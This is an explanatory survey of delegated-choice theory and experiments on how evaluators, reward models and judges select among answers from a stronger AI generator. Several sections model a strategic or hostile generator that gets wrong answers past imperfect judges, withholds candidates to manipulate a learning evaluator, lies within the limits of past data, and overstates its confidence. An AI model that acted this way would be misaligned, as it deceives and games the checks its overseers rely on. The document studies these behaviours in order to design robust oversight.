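In the original model, the generator has no reason to lie about a proposal's value, because the evaluator can verify it. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025), the generator can lie, and the evaluator must pay to check. There are *n* options with independent values *X*ᵢ. The evaluator knows each option's distribution and can pay *c*ᵢ to learn the exact value of option *i*. It can inspect several options or select one without inspecting it. The generator sees all the values for free, and the evaluator may have to pay a fee to consult it. Before consulting the generator, the evaluator commits to what it will inspect and select after each possible message.

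No rule in this model guarantees a fixed share of the full-information benchmark. Suppose there are ten options, each worth 10 with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing, and inspecting one costs 10. The best option is worth 6.5 on average. Inspection never pays, since it costs as much as the evaluator could gain. If the evaluator accepts proposals without inspection, a generator with a fixed favourite names that favourite whatever it is worth, so the evaluator gets 1 on average, or 15 percent of the benchmark. With 100 options, each worth 100 with probability 1/100 and costing 100 to inspect, the share is 1.6 percent. (The paper's own proof uses a lower inspection cost, but an evaluator that paid it only when the generator made a proposal would still get over a third of the benchmark. The cost has to be higher for the argument to work.)

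Hajiaghayi and colleagues therefore compare rules with the best one available to an evaluator that faces the same costs and does not know the generator's preferences. If consulting the generator is free, the better of two simple rules secures a third of this weaker benchmark:

- Pick the option with the highest average value, without inspecting anything. This yields *M* = max E[*X*ᵢ].
- Ask for one proposal, inspect it, and accept it if its value minus its inspection cost reaches a threshold. This yields at least half of *N* = E[max(*X*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)⁺], by the same argument as the original one-half guarantee.

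The proof shows that no rule can beat *M* + *N* against every generator. It uses a generator that prefers options with low inspection costs. If the evaluator selects an option without having inspected anything with an equal or higher inspection cost, the choice does not depend on that option's value, so these selections contribute at most *M*. In all other cases, the evaluator has incurred at least the selected option's inspection cost, so these selections contribute at most *N*. If the better simple rule yields *B*, then *M* is at most *B* and *N* is at most 2*B*, so the best possible result is at most 3*B*.

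If all options take the same effort to inspect, the guaranteed share rises to one half. This case seems more relevant to language models, because checking one answer to a question usually takes about as much effort as checking another.

The evaluator needs both rules, testing proposals and choosing blindly, because each fails badly in some cases. Suppose a generator has 100 candidate programs, each of which works with probability 1/100. A working program is worth 1 and a test costs 0.02. Testing programs one by one loses value, since each test costs twice its average gain, and picking one blindly yields 0.01. But if the generator knows which programs work and proposes a working one whenever there is one, the evaluator needs only one test and gets 0.62 on average. If instead an option is worth 1 half the time and costs 1 to inspect, testing proposals yields nothing, while a blind choice yields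 0.5.

A fee for consulting the generator reduces the share the evaluator is guaranteed. If the fee is a fraction α of *N*, with α below one half, the guaranteed share is (1 − 2α)/(3 − 4α). For example, a fee of a quarter of *N* lowers the share from a third to a quarter. For very high fees, the evaluator can search alone and still secure about half of the weaker benchmark. Whether it can secure a fixed share for fees between these two ranges is an open problem.

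### When the evaluator can only restrict the options

Some evaluators cannot check a proposal at all but know how the generator is biased. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) studies an evaluator that can only decide beforehand which options to permit. The generator then picks its favourite permitted option. Each option *i* has a random value *v*ᵢ, which only the generator sees, and a fixed bias *b*ᵢ, which both sides know. If the generator picks option *i*, the evaluator gets *v*ᵢ and the generator gets *v*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ.

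In one of the paper's examples, a firm buys equipment for a specialist who can judge quality but doesn't pay, so the specialist's bias towards each option is that option's price. A threshold permits every option whose bias is at most some number *t*, so in this example it is a budget.

No menu guarantees a fixed share of the full-information benchmark. Suppose each of *n* options is worth slightly less than 1 with probability 1/*n* and otherwise nothing, and the generator's biases toward them are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The generator always picks the permitted option with the largest bias, because the biases differ by at least 1 and the values by less than 1. Whichever options the evaluator permits, it gets about 1/*n* on average, while the best option averages at least 0.63.

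Finding the best menu is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. But there are at most *n* different thresholds, so the evaluator can try them all. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that if the options' values are independent, the best threshold achieves at least a third of what the best menu achieves.

To see why, let *u* be the largest bias on the best menu. The generator can always pick the option with that bias, so whatever it picks gives it at least *u*. If it picks an option with bias *b*, that option is worth at least *u* − *b* to the evaluator. The evaluator's payoff is then the bias gap, *u* − *b*, plus a surplus. A threshold of *u* gives the evaluator at least the average surplus, and a suitable stricter threshold gives it at least half the average bias gap. The best menu is therefore worth at most one threshold's payoff plus twice another's.

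The next table adapts the paper's example of a case where thresholds do badly.

| Option | Bias | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.002 one time in ten, else nothing |
| 2 | 0.899 | always 0.104 |
| 3 | 0.900 | always 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.999 | always 0.005 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 one time in ten, else nothing |

The best menu permits options 1, 3 and 5. The generator picks option 5 or option 1 when either is good and option 3 otherwise, so the menu gives the evaluator 0.272 on average. A threshold that admits option 3 also admits option 2, which the generator always prefers to option 1. If the threshold admits option 5, it also admits option 4, which is nearly worthless and displaces the first three. No threshold yields more than 0.105, or 38 percent of the best menu's value, and that share falls toward a third as good outcomes become rarer.

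If the generator also has an outside option of random value that the evaluator can't forbid, the threshold's guarantee can fall to the order of 1/*n*. This happens only when the best menu relies on extremely large and rare values.

*Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (Bowers, Garbea and colleagues, 2025) improves on thresholds with an algorithm that gets as close to the best menu as the user likes, though getting closer takes longer. The algorithm also works with an outside option. It relies on the fact that, under the best menu with no outside option, the 10 percent of outcomes that are worst for the generator provide at most 20 percent of the evaluator's value. So when the evaluator chooses the menu well, the two sides tend to do well at the same time, even though their preferences differ.

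These results suggest a way to manage a language model whose answers the user can't judge. For example, if an AI shopping agent earns a known commission on each product, the user could forbid products with a commission above some limit. This is an inference from the theory, and it requires the bias to be known and fixed. It would not help against a model that writes subtly wrong legal advice, because no list of permitted answers separates good advice from bad.

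### When checks are cheap but sometimes wrong

In delegated search models, inspection may take a lot of resources, but it is always accurate. Reward models and language-model judges take few resources to run, but they make mistakes. With open sampling, these mistakes determine the highest precision the evaluator can reach. They do much more harm when a generator searches privately and has an incentive to get a wrong answer accepted.

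No published result covers this case, but the success formula's assumptions are enough to work out an example. A candidate is both wrong and acceptable with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the generator's accuracy and *f* the evaluator's false-accept rate. If the generator can predict which candidates will pass, it succeeds whenever at least one of its *n* candidates is of this kind, which has probability

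1 − (1 − (1 − *p*)*f*)^*n*

The table applies this to the earlier worked cases, with a moderate generator (*p* = 0.6, *f* = 0.3) and a strong one (*p* = 0.95, *f* = 0.7). Each figure is the chance that the evaluator ends up with a wrong answer.

| Candidates | Moderate, hostile private search | Moderate, open sampling | Strong, hostile private search | Strong, open sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
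| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

With 32 candidates from the moderate generator, a hostile private search makes a wrong answer almost certain, while open sampling keeps the success rate at its ceiling of 0.82. About two thirds of the time, even a generator that rarely makes mistakes can find one that passes the evaluator's check.

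The one-half guarantee does not hold here because passing the threshold no longer ensures a minimum value. If a worthless answer can pass, a larger search gives the generator more chances to find one.

The evaluator therefore has to be far more accurate against a hostile private search than against open sampling. With the moderate generator and 32 candidates, the chance of a wrong answer under open sampling stays below 5 percent if *f* is below about 0.07. Against the hostile search, *f* has to be below 0.004, and this limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. A formal proof checker can meet this standard, but a reward model probably can't.

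The example assumes that the generator knows the evaluator's blind spots. Suppose instead that it can tell right answers from wrong ones but can't predict the verdicts. With one proposal, the moderate generator gets a wrong answer accepted at most 30 percent of the time, however long it searches. If the user lets it try again after each rejection, this limit rises to about 66 percent over three attempts, assuming independent verdicts. Prediction matters less for the strong generator because its evaluator accepts most wrong answers. With eight candidates, its chance of getting a wrong answer accepted is 24 percent without prediction and 25 percent with it.

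These are worst cases, and most language models should fall somewhere between hostile search and open sampling.

### Why the evaluator has to know the distribution

Even an evaluator that judges perfectly needs some idea of what candidates to expect. Suppose a generator always has two candidates. It prefers the first, which is worth 1 to the evaluator. The second is worth almost nothing to the generator, and is worth either always 0 or always 1,000 to the evaluator, depending on the kind of problem.

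An evaluator that knew which case it faced could get the best available value by accepting the favourite in the first case and refusing it in the second. Without this knowledge, it has to use one rule for both. It may get 1 when 1,000 was available if it accepts the favourite, or nothing when 1 was available if it refuses. Accepting the favourite at random doesn't help, because a generator that cares little enough about the other candidate will still propose its favourite. Since the 1,000 could be any larger number, no rule can guarantee any fixed share of the best available value.

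The evaluator also needs to know *n*, the size of the search, but mistakes about it do less damage. In the earlier example with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best threshold against an opposed generator was about 0.60 for four candidates and 0.95 for 100. The table shows what happens if the evaluator uses the wrong threshold.

| Threshold | Actual number of candidates | Evaluator's payoff | Share of the benchmark |
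|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.65 | 82% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 0.61 | 62% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.95 | 96% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.18 | 23% |

Overestimating the size of the search does much more harm than underestimating it, because a threshold that is too high usually leaves the evaluator with nothing. A user who can't tell how many approaches a reasoning model considered should therefore probably set the threshold for a small search.

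For language models, the distribution of values is easier to learn than the size of a private search. The user can estimate the distribution by grading a sample of ordinary answers to similar questions, which some methods for choosing *N* in best-of-*N* already require.

### Learning from repeated proposals

An evaluator that doesn't know the distribution at first may be able to learn a good threshold if it faces the same kind of task many times. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator that announces a new acceptance rule in each of *T* rounds. After each proposal, the evaluator learns what the proposal was worth to both sides. The paper measures *regret*, the evaluator's total shortfall compared with the best fixed rule it could have chosen if it had known the distribution from the start.

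Learning is easiest if the candidates never change and the generator optimizes only for the current round. The evaluator can then raise its threshold just above the last proposal until no candidate meets it. With the three candidates from the first example, worth (2, 9), (7, 5) and (10, 1), the evaluator gets 2, then 7, then 10, then nothing, after which it keeps the threshold at 10. Its regret is 8 + 3 + 0 + 10 = 21, whether there are 10 rounds or 10,000. A more elaborate method limits regret to the order of log log *T* even if the number of candidates is very large.

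If the candidates vary randomly from round to round, the evaluator has to estimate how well each threshold works on average. Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues treat each of a small set of thresholds as a slot machine with an unknown payout and use a standard method to find the best one. Regret over *T* rounds is then on the order of √(*T* log *T*), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. With 10,000 rounds, the method would test only about six thresholds. The result requires the average payoff to have a single peak as the threshold varies.

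A generator that plans ahead can disrupt this learning. In the example with three candidates, it could propose nothing once the evaluator rejects (2, 9). The evaluator might conclude that no better candidate exists and lower its threshold, and the generator would then get 9 in every later round. If the generator gives distant rounds the same weight as the current one, no method can reduce the average loss to zero.

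The evaluator can counter this by delaying its use of what it learns, provided the generator cares less about later rounds. Suppose each round is worth 90 percent as much to the generator as the one before. If the evaluator waits about 70 rounds before using what it has learned, the generator can gain at most about 0.01 by withholding a good candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1. When values are fixed, regret then grows only with log *T*, as long as each accepted proposal is worth at least some known minimum to the generator. Without a meaningful minimum, a generator that gains almost nothing from the better candidate may still benefit from withholding it, because it gives up so little now, and the evaluator can keep losing a fixed amount per round.

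If the evaluator doesn't know of any minimum, the paper must instead assume that the candidates' values lie close together and that candidates with similar values to the evaluator also have similar values to the generator. Even then, the evaluator may lose up to about the gap between neighbouring candidates in every round.

A language model with fixed weights and no memory between tasks seems closer to the short-sighted generator, so a company that gives it thousands of similar tasks could probably learn a good threshold. But the method works only if the company finds out each proposal's true value. The company also has to start again if the provider replaces the model, since the distribution may change.

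### When the generator's aims are unknown

The generator's aims don't affect the one-half guarantee, but they matter a great deal when the evaluator can't check proposals, because the evaluator then has to decide how much influence to give a system that may be helpful or hostile.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) examines this decision with the example of a hospital. The hospital gains 1 for each treated patient who needs treatment and loses 1 for each treated patient who doesn't. The hospital knows from past data what share of patients need treatment. It can give an AI an additional attribute of each patient and ask how that attribute relates to need. The AI may lie, but its report must match the past data, or the hospital would notice.

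Suppose 30 percent of patients need treatment and the attribute marks a share *q* of all patients, where *q* is at most 30 percent. The hospital gains at most *q*, which happens when all the marked patients need treatment and the AI reports this. It loses at most *q*, which happens when none of them need treatment and the AI claims that they do. The AI can't persuade the hospital to treat the unmarked patients, because the hospital would do so only if at least half of them needed treatment, and past data rule this out.

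Raising *q* thus improves the best case and worsens the worst case by the same amount. A hospital that puts the chance of a hostile AI below one half should use an attribute that marks 30 percent of patients, and a more suspicious hospital should give the AI no information. A hospital that can't accept losses above 10 percent can choose an attribute that marks 10 percent of patients.

A hostile AI can do more damage when need is more evenly balanced, because more lies fit the data. If 40 percent of patients need treatment and the attribute marks exactly those patients, the AI can claim that the marked group has no need and that two thirds of the other group do. This matches the overall figure of 40 percent, and the hospital treats the 60 percent who don't need it. The hospital's choices are then as follows:

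| Share of patients the attribute marks | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of a hostile AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The middle option works because an attribute that marks fewer than 20 percent of patients leaves too many unmarked patients for the AI to make a case for treating them. Fudenberg and Liang conclude that an evaluator that doesn't know how the AI will use information can still control how many decisions the AI can affect. By analogy, a company that can't verify a model's answers could let the model decide only a small share of cases, chosen so that errors elsewhere would contradict existing records.

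In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it is rational to hand over a decision entirely. They weigh how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning which options and problems it has access to. They prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the principal would agree with the agent's ranking of any two actions after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. For a limited set of decisions, delegation can be worthwhile even if the agent's values differ considerably from the principal's.

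One of their examples shows how misalignment can outweigh better information. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get 0. If she decides herself, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob knows one of the two values the box does not contain, but his payoff from opening it is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers. If Bob shared her payoffs, delegating to him would give her 2.33 on average. With his actual payoffs she gets 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

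In another example, Alice can choose from three kinds of box, which are worth 0.67 on average if she opens only those with a non-negative expected value. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also choose from two better kinds, which raises the average to 1.90. This wider choice makes delegating worthwhile for Alice as long as Bob keeps less than 1.23 for himself.

The second example is closer to the usual reason for using a strong language model, that it can find answers the evaluator can't. It also suggests that an evaluator may rationally accept proposals it can't fully check, because a biased selection of excellent answers may still be better than anything it could produce alone. But the generator's reach can also expose the evaluator to much worse outcomes than it would face alone, so the evaluator needs some idea of how bad the worst proposals could be.

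### When approval depends on the generator's stated confidence

An evaluator that can't judge a proposal might ask the generator how confident it is. This gives the generator a reason to exaggerate, even if the evaluator also rewards it for accuracy. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that exaggeration is unavoidable under the best approval rule, but that the evaluator can take this into account.

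In the paper's model, the generator knows the probability *p* that its proposed action will succeed and reports a probability *r*. A scoring rule penalises inaccurate reports once the outcome is known. Under the Brier score, a standard rule of this kind, exaggerating increases the generator's average penalty by (*r* − *p*)². The generator gains a fixed amount from approval, 0.09 in the paper's main example. The evaluator benefits from approving an action only if *p* is at least 0.4.

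If the evaluator approves every report of at least 0.4, a generator with a *p* of 0.2 will report 0.4, because it loses 0.04 in accuracy but gains 0.09 from approval. Every generator with a *p* of at least 0.1 gets approved, including many that shouldn't be.

The solution is to raise the cut-off to 0.7. A generator will report 0.7 only if (0.7 − *p*)² is at most 0.09, so *p* must be at least 0.4. The evaluator then approves exactly the actions it would have approved if it had known *p*. Generators with a *p* between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7, which overstates *p* and would mislead anyone who used the reports for another purpose, such as estimating how often the actions will fail.

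Under the Brier score, this cut-off generally equals the break-even probability plus the square root of the value of approval. It does not depend on how common good and bad proposals are, so an evaluator that knows nothing about the distribution can still use it. A gradual rule can also work, but only if it is steep enough. In this example, a linear rise in the chance of approval must go from 0 to 1 over a range of at most 0.15.

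For the method to work, the evaluator must keep to the cut-off, even when a report of 0.6 seems good enough. It must also be able to score the report against an outcome, which is difficult for a research idea or a legal strategy. Finally, approval can't be worth too much to the generator. In this example, if it were worth more than 0.36, some generators with a *p* below 0.4 would gain by reporting complete certainty, and no cut-off would keep them out.

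For language models, the hardest requirement to meet is probably knowing how much the generator values approval compared with accuracy. If approval were worth 0.16 instead of 0.09, a cut-off of 0.7 would let through every action with a *p* of at least 0.3. If it were worth only 0.04, the evaluator would reject good actions with a *p* between 0.4 and 0.5. Developers may train a model both to state its confidence accurately and to complete tasks that require approval, but nobody has a direct measure of how the model trades one against the other.

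## Whether selection helps less as the generator grows stronger

Selection may help less with a stronger generator for two reasons. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, so there is less to correct, which is no cause for concern. But its remaining mistakes may also be harder for the evaluator to catch, which would raise the false-accept rate *f* and the share of wrong answers that more sampling cannot remove. Experiments have found both effects, although the size of the second is less clear.

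### Subtler mistakes

*Variation in Verification* tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model served as both generator and evaluator, so most judged answers from both weaker and stronger models. The evaluator saw a problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

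Evaluators were much more likely to accept wrong answers from strong generators than from weak ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B. Acceptance rates for correct answers varied far less. Most evaluators accepted over 70 percent of correct answers from any generator, and nearly all of those from the strongest generators.

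Suppose a generator is right half the time and the evaluator accepts 95 percent of its correct answers. If the evaluator rejects 68 percent of wrong answers, selection can raise accuracy from 50 percent to at most 75 percent. If it rejects only 17 percent, selection can raise accuracy to at most 53 percent.

The likely reason is that weak generators make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong generator that overlooks a case early tends to build a consistent argument on the mistake. A separate language model that searched the solutions for surface errors found fewer as generators improved.

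Selection helped weak to medium generators most. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. GPT-4o detected a high share of the errors of weak to medium generators and still accepted a fairly high share of their correct answers. It detected a far smaller share of the strongest generators' errors, which limited the gain from selection.

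A better evaluator does not necessarily make selection more useful when the generator is strong. The paper compared GPT-4o and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as evaluators, grouping problems by how often each generator solved them. Within a group, strong and weak generators have similar numbers of errors to remove, which makes the comparison fairer. With strong generators, neither evaluator raised accuracy by more than about 10 points, and their results differed little. The two also gave similar results on very easy problems, where there was little to correct, and on very hard ones, where both judged badly.

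An evaluator's own ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, where its correlation with accurate judgement was above 0.9. This is partly because evaluators often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When an evaluator wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake 39 percent of the time. An evaluator that works this way loses much of the advantage that checking is supposed to have over solving.

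These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the paper found the same decline in error detection with reasoning models and with the larger Qwen3-235B.

### Incomplete tests and weaker programmers

An older experiment seems to suggest the opposite. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. The original tests, which are incomplete, served as the evaluator, and much larger test sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, showed which of the accepted programs were correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per exercise on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

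In one exercise, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed the tests, a larger share were wrong when a weaker model had written them. For some models, this share was so high that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

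They also found that the best number of attempts is often small if a wrong program does more harm than no program. This is because a model usually solves easy exercises within a few attempts, so the exercises that need many attempts are mostly hard. On hard exercises, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

Their simple model of Llama 3.1 8B illustrates this. It treats 58 percent of exercises as easy, with each program correct 87 percent of the time, and the rest as hard, with each program correct 13 percent of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the model stops at the first program that passes, these values imply the following chances:

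| Attempt | Chance that it is needed | If needed, chance of accepting a correct program | If needed, chance of accepting a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 18% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should give up after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does more than about five times as much, the model should not try at all. In the experiment, where a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. The success formula does not show this effect because it counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad.

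### Two error rates that can move in opposite directions

*Variation in Verification* measured *f*, the chance that the evaluator accepts a given wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which also depends on how many wrong answers the generator produces.

Iyengar calculated *f* from the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released. On HumanEval, *f* rose from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by *f* almost matched the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97, and the correlation was 0.95 for ten models on MBPP.

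The next table combines these two values of *f* with illustrative accuracies of 10 and 90 percent, for 1,000 programs from each model. It assumes that every correct program passes.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Chance that a wrong program passes | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs that pass | about 14 | 31 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

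The tests are about 20 times as likely to miss a wrong program from the strong model as one from the weak model, yet a program that passes is more likely to be correct if the strong model wrote it. Both findings can therefore be right. But the strong model's subtler errors still let more wrong programs pass. If the tests caught them as reliably as the weak model's errors, only about 0.2 percent of the strong model's passing programs would be wrong.

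More generally, the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls as long as the odds of a correct answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), rise faster than the ratio *f*/*t*. From the weak model to the strong one, the odds increase 81-fold and *f* about 21-fold. Further progress could reverse the trend. In a hypothetical case where accuracy rose from 90 to 95 percent and *f* from 31 to 70 percent, the odds would only double, and a slightly larger share of the accepted programs would be wrong.

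Some of the rise in *f* may come from a badly set threshold. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on MATH-500, using 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only nine, which is what chance would produce. The reward models gave higher scores to both the right and wrong answers of the larger model, but separated right from wrong about as well as they did for the smaller one.

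A user can correct such a shift by grading a sample of answers and choosing a new threshold whenever the generator changes. Best-of-*N* doesn't need the correction, because it only compares answers from the same generator. Pass/fail tests have no threshold to adjust, and neither do the verdicts in *Variation in Verification*, which came without scores. Greater leniency may therefore account for some of the decline it measured. The evaluators also accepted more correct answers from strong generators, which fits this explanation. The reward-model comparison covers only two generators from one family, so it can't show how much of the decline comes from leniency and how much from subtler errors.

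### Combining weak evaluators

Several weak evaluators may judge better together than any of them alone. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a rule for answers that vary in quality. If quality and the evaluator's score are both normally distributed with correlation ρ, best-of-*N* selection achieves a fraction ρ of the gain from a perfect evaluator, whatever *N* is. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the fraction was 50.2 percent.

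Under the same assumptions, averaging the scores of *k* equally good evaluators with independent errors raises the correlation to

ρ/√(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/*k*)

Four evaluators, each with a correlation of 0.5, would therefore together achieve 76 percent of the gain from a perfect evaluator, and ten would achieve 88 percent. Real evaluators share many errors, so the improvement is usually smaller.

The evaluators also differ in quality, and a plain average gives the worst as much weight as the best. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) instead weights evaluators by their estimated accuracy, using Weaver, the combined score that Iyengar tested. Weaver estimates their accuracy from how often they agree with each other. It needs correct answers for only about 1 percent of the questions, to estimate how often the generator is right.

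A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose three evaluators make independent errors, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Evaluators A and B agree 74 percent of the time, A and C 66 percent, and B and C 62 percent. If *a* and *b* are the accuracies of A and B, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

The pairs AB, AC and BC give 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so if A is better than chance, its accuracy is 90 percent. The same calculation gives 80 percent for B and 70 percent for C. The method doesn't require any known correct answers, but if two evaluators make the same mistakes, it counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

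Saad-Falcon and colleagues applied Weaver to 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, with 33 reward models and language-model judges. Average accuracy over four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions was as follows:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
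| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

This suggests that much of the apparent ceiling comes from using evaluators poorly. The result for science is less certain than the others. Weaver reached 72.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, but only about 43 percent in Iyengar's test on a wider set of GPQA questions. The generators and questions differ, so the lower score isn't a failed replication, but users should check the method on their own questions before relying on it.

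### Choosing among an agent's patches

Software agents provide more recent evidence. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches for each of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The same model then chose one without seeing the hidden tests that decide whether a patch works. It judged each patch separately, discarded those with no support, and paired up the rest, comparing each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the patch shown first.

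A single attempt fixed 67.0 percent of the bugs, and the patch selected from eight fixed 76.4 percent. At least one of the eight worked for 79.0 percent of the bugs, so selection achieved 78 percent of the possible gain. In 89 percent of the remaining failures, none of the eight worked, so a better evaluator could not have helped. Doubling the number of patches to 16 raised the 79.0 percent limit only to 79.2 percent.

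Sunkaraneni and colleagues explain the gain with a theorem in the style of boosting, a machine learning method that combines many weak predictors into a strong one. If an evaluator picks the better of two candidates with probability ½ + σ, the majority of *r* independent votes is wrong with probability at most e^(−2*r*σ²). When σ is 0.1, about 150 votes bring this bound below 5 percent.

However, the theorem requires an advantage on every pair, not just on average. An evaluator that is always right on 60 percent of pairs and always wrong on the rest also has an average σ of 0.1, but repeating its votes changes nothing. The experiment was closer to this case. One vote per pair led to 75.5 percent of bugs fixed, three votes to 76.2 percent and fifteen to 75.9 percent.

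The study also applied a simpler procedure, with three votes per pair and no separate judgements, to patches from four generators.

| Generator | Average patch | Selected patch | At least one of eight works | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |

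Selection achieved the largest share of the possible gain with the most accurate generator, and it did not help less as accuracy rose, but four models within a narrow range are too few to establish a trend. For Gemma-4-31B, choosing the patch most similar to the others scored 62.6 percent, which was better than the judge.

An evaluator's information can matter as much as its capability. The judge's advantage σ on the same Qwen3.6-27B patches rose from 0.04 to 0.09 when it could see the rest of the software as well as the patch, and the share of the possible gain rose from 24 to 40 percent.

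The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified are incomplete. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 bugs, and the success rates of existing agents fell by 14.6 points on average. Some patches counted as successes in the selection study are therefore probably wrong, including some counted in its figure for perfect selection.

### Evaluators that are really weaker

Few of these gains come from an evaluator that is weaker than the generator. GPT-5.4 nano judged its own outputs, and some of Weaver's evaluators were slightly larger than the generator. Even in a smaller version of the experiment, where Weaver reached 70.0 percent, the largest evaluators were the same size as the generator, at 8 billion parameters.

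Sunkaraneni and colleagues used a smaller judge for mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B selected among answers from Qwen2.5-3B and raised accuracy on hard MATH problems from 48.8 to 71.2 percent, close to the limit of 75.0 percent. But the judge comes from a newer generation of models and may well be better at mathematics. It also processed nearly 50 times as many tokens as the generator.

Weaver offers a clearer case of a small evaluator, a 400-million-parameter model that Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained to reproduce the combined scores of all 33 evaluators. It retained about 98 percent of Weaver's accuracy on answers from the 70-billion-parameter generator. The small model could hardly have solved the questions itself, but it learned from much larger evaluators on questions from the same datasets. The result therefore shows that an evaluator can judge well with little compute after learning from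 a stronger system, but not that a weak evaluator can do so on its own.

Without such training, small evaluators do less well. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) studied a related setting in which the generator revises its answer after feedback. Untrained evaluators with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters did no better than the 8-billion-parameter generator checking itself.

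Training on a particular kind of choice can also make a small model a better judge than a large one. *SWE-Manager* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick the best of several proposals for a software task. It chose correctly 53 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for GPT-5 with access to the code. The small model's accuracy fell from 74 percent with two proposals to 62 percent with three, but this doesn't mean that its judgement got worse, because the accuracy of guessing would also fall, from 50 to 33 percent. With six or more proposals, GPT-5 with access to the code was slightly better than the small model.

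The most direct evidence on evaluators that are actually weaker than their generators is still *Variation in Verification*, where Qwen2.5-7B gained little from filtering strong generators' answers. It is unclear how far this applies to the best current models. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested whether judges can recognise wrong programs that have already passed a set of tests. The judges had only weak success with programs written by two models from leading laboratories. But those models ranked about 16th and 17th on a coding index in July 2026, roughly eight months behind the strongest. The paper also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, but cautions that differences between the experiments could explain the contrast with the larger models. It draws no conclusion about whether the strongest models' errors are easier or harder to recognise.

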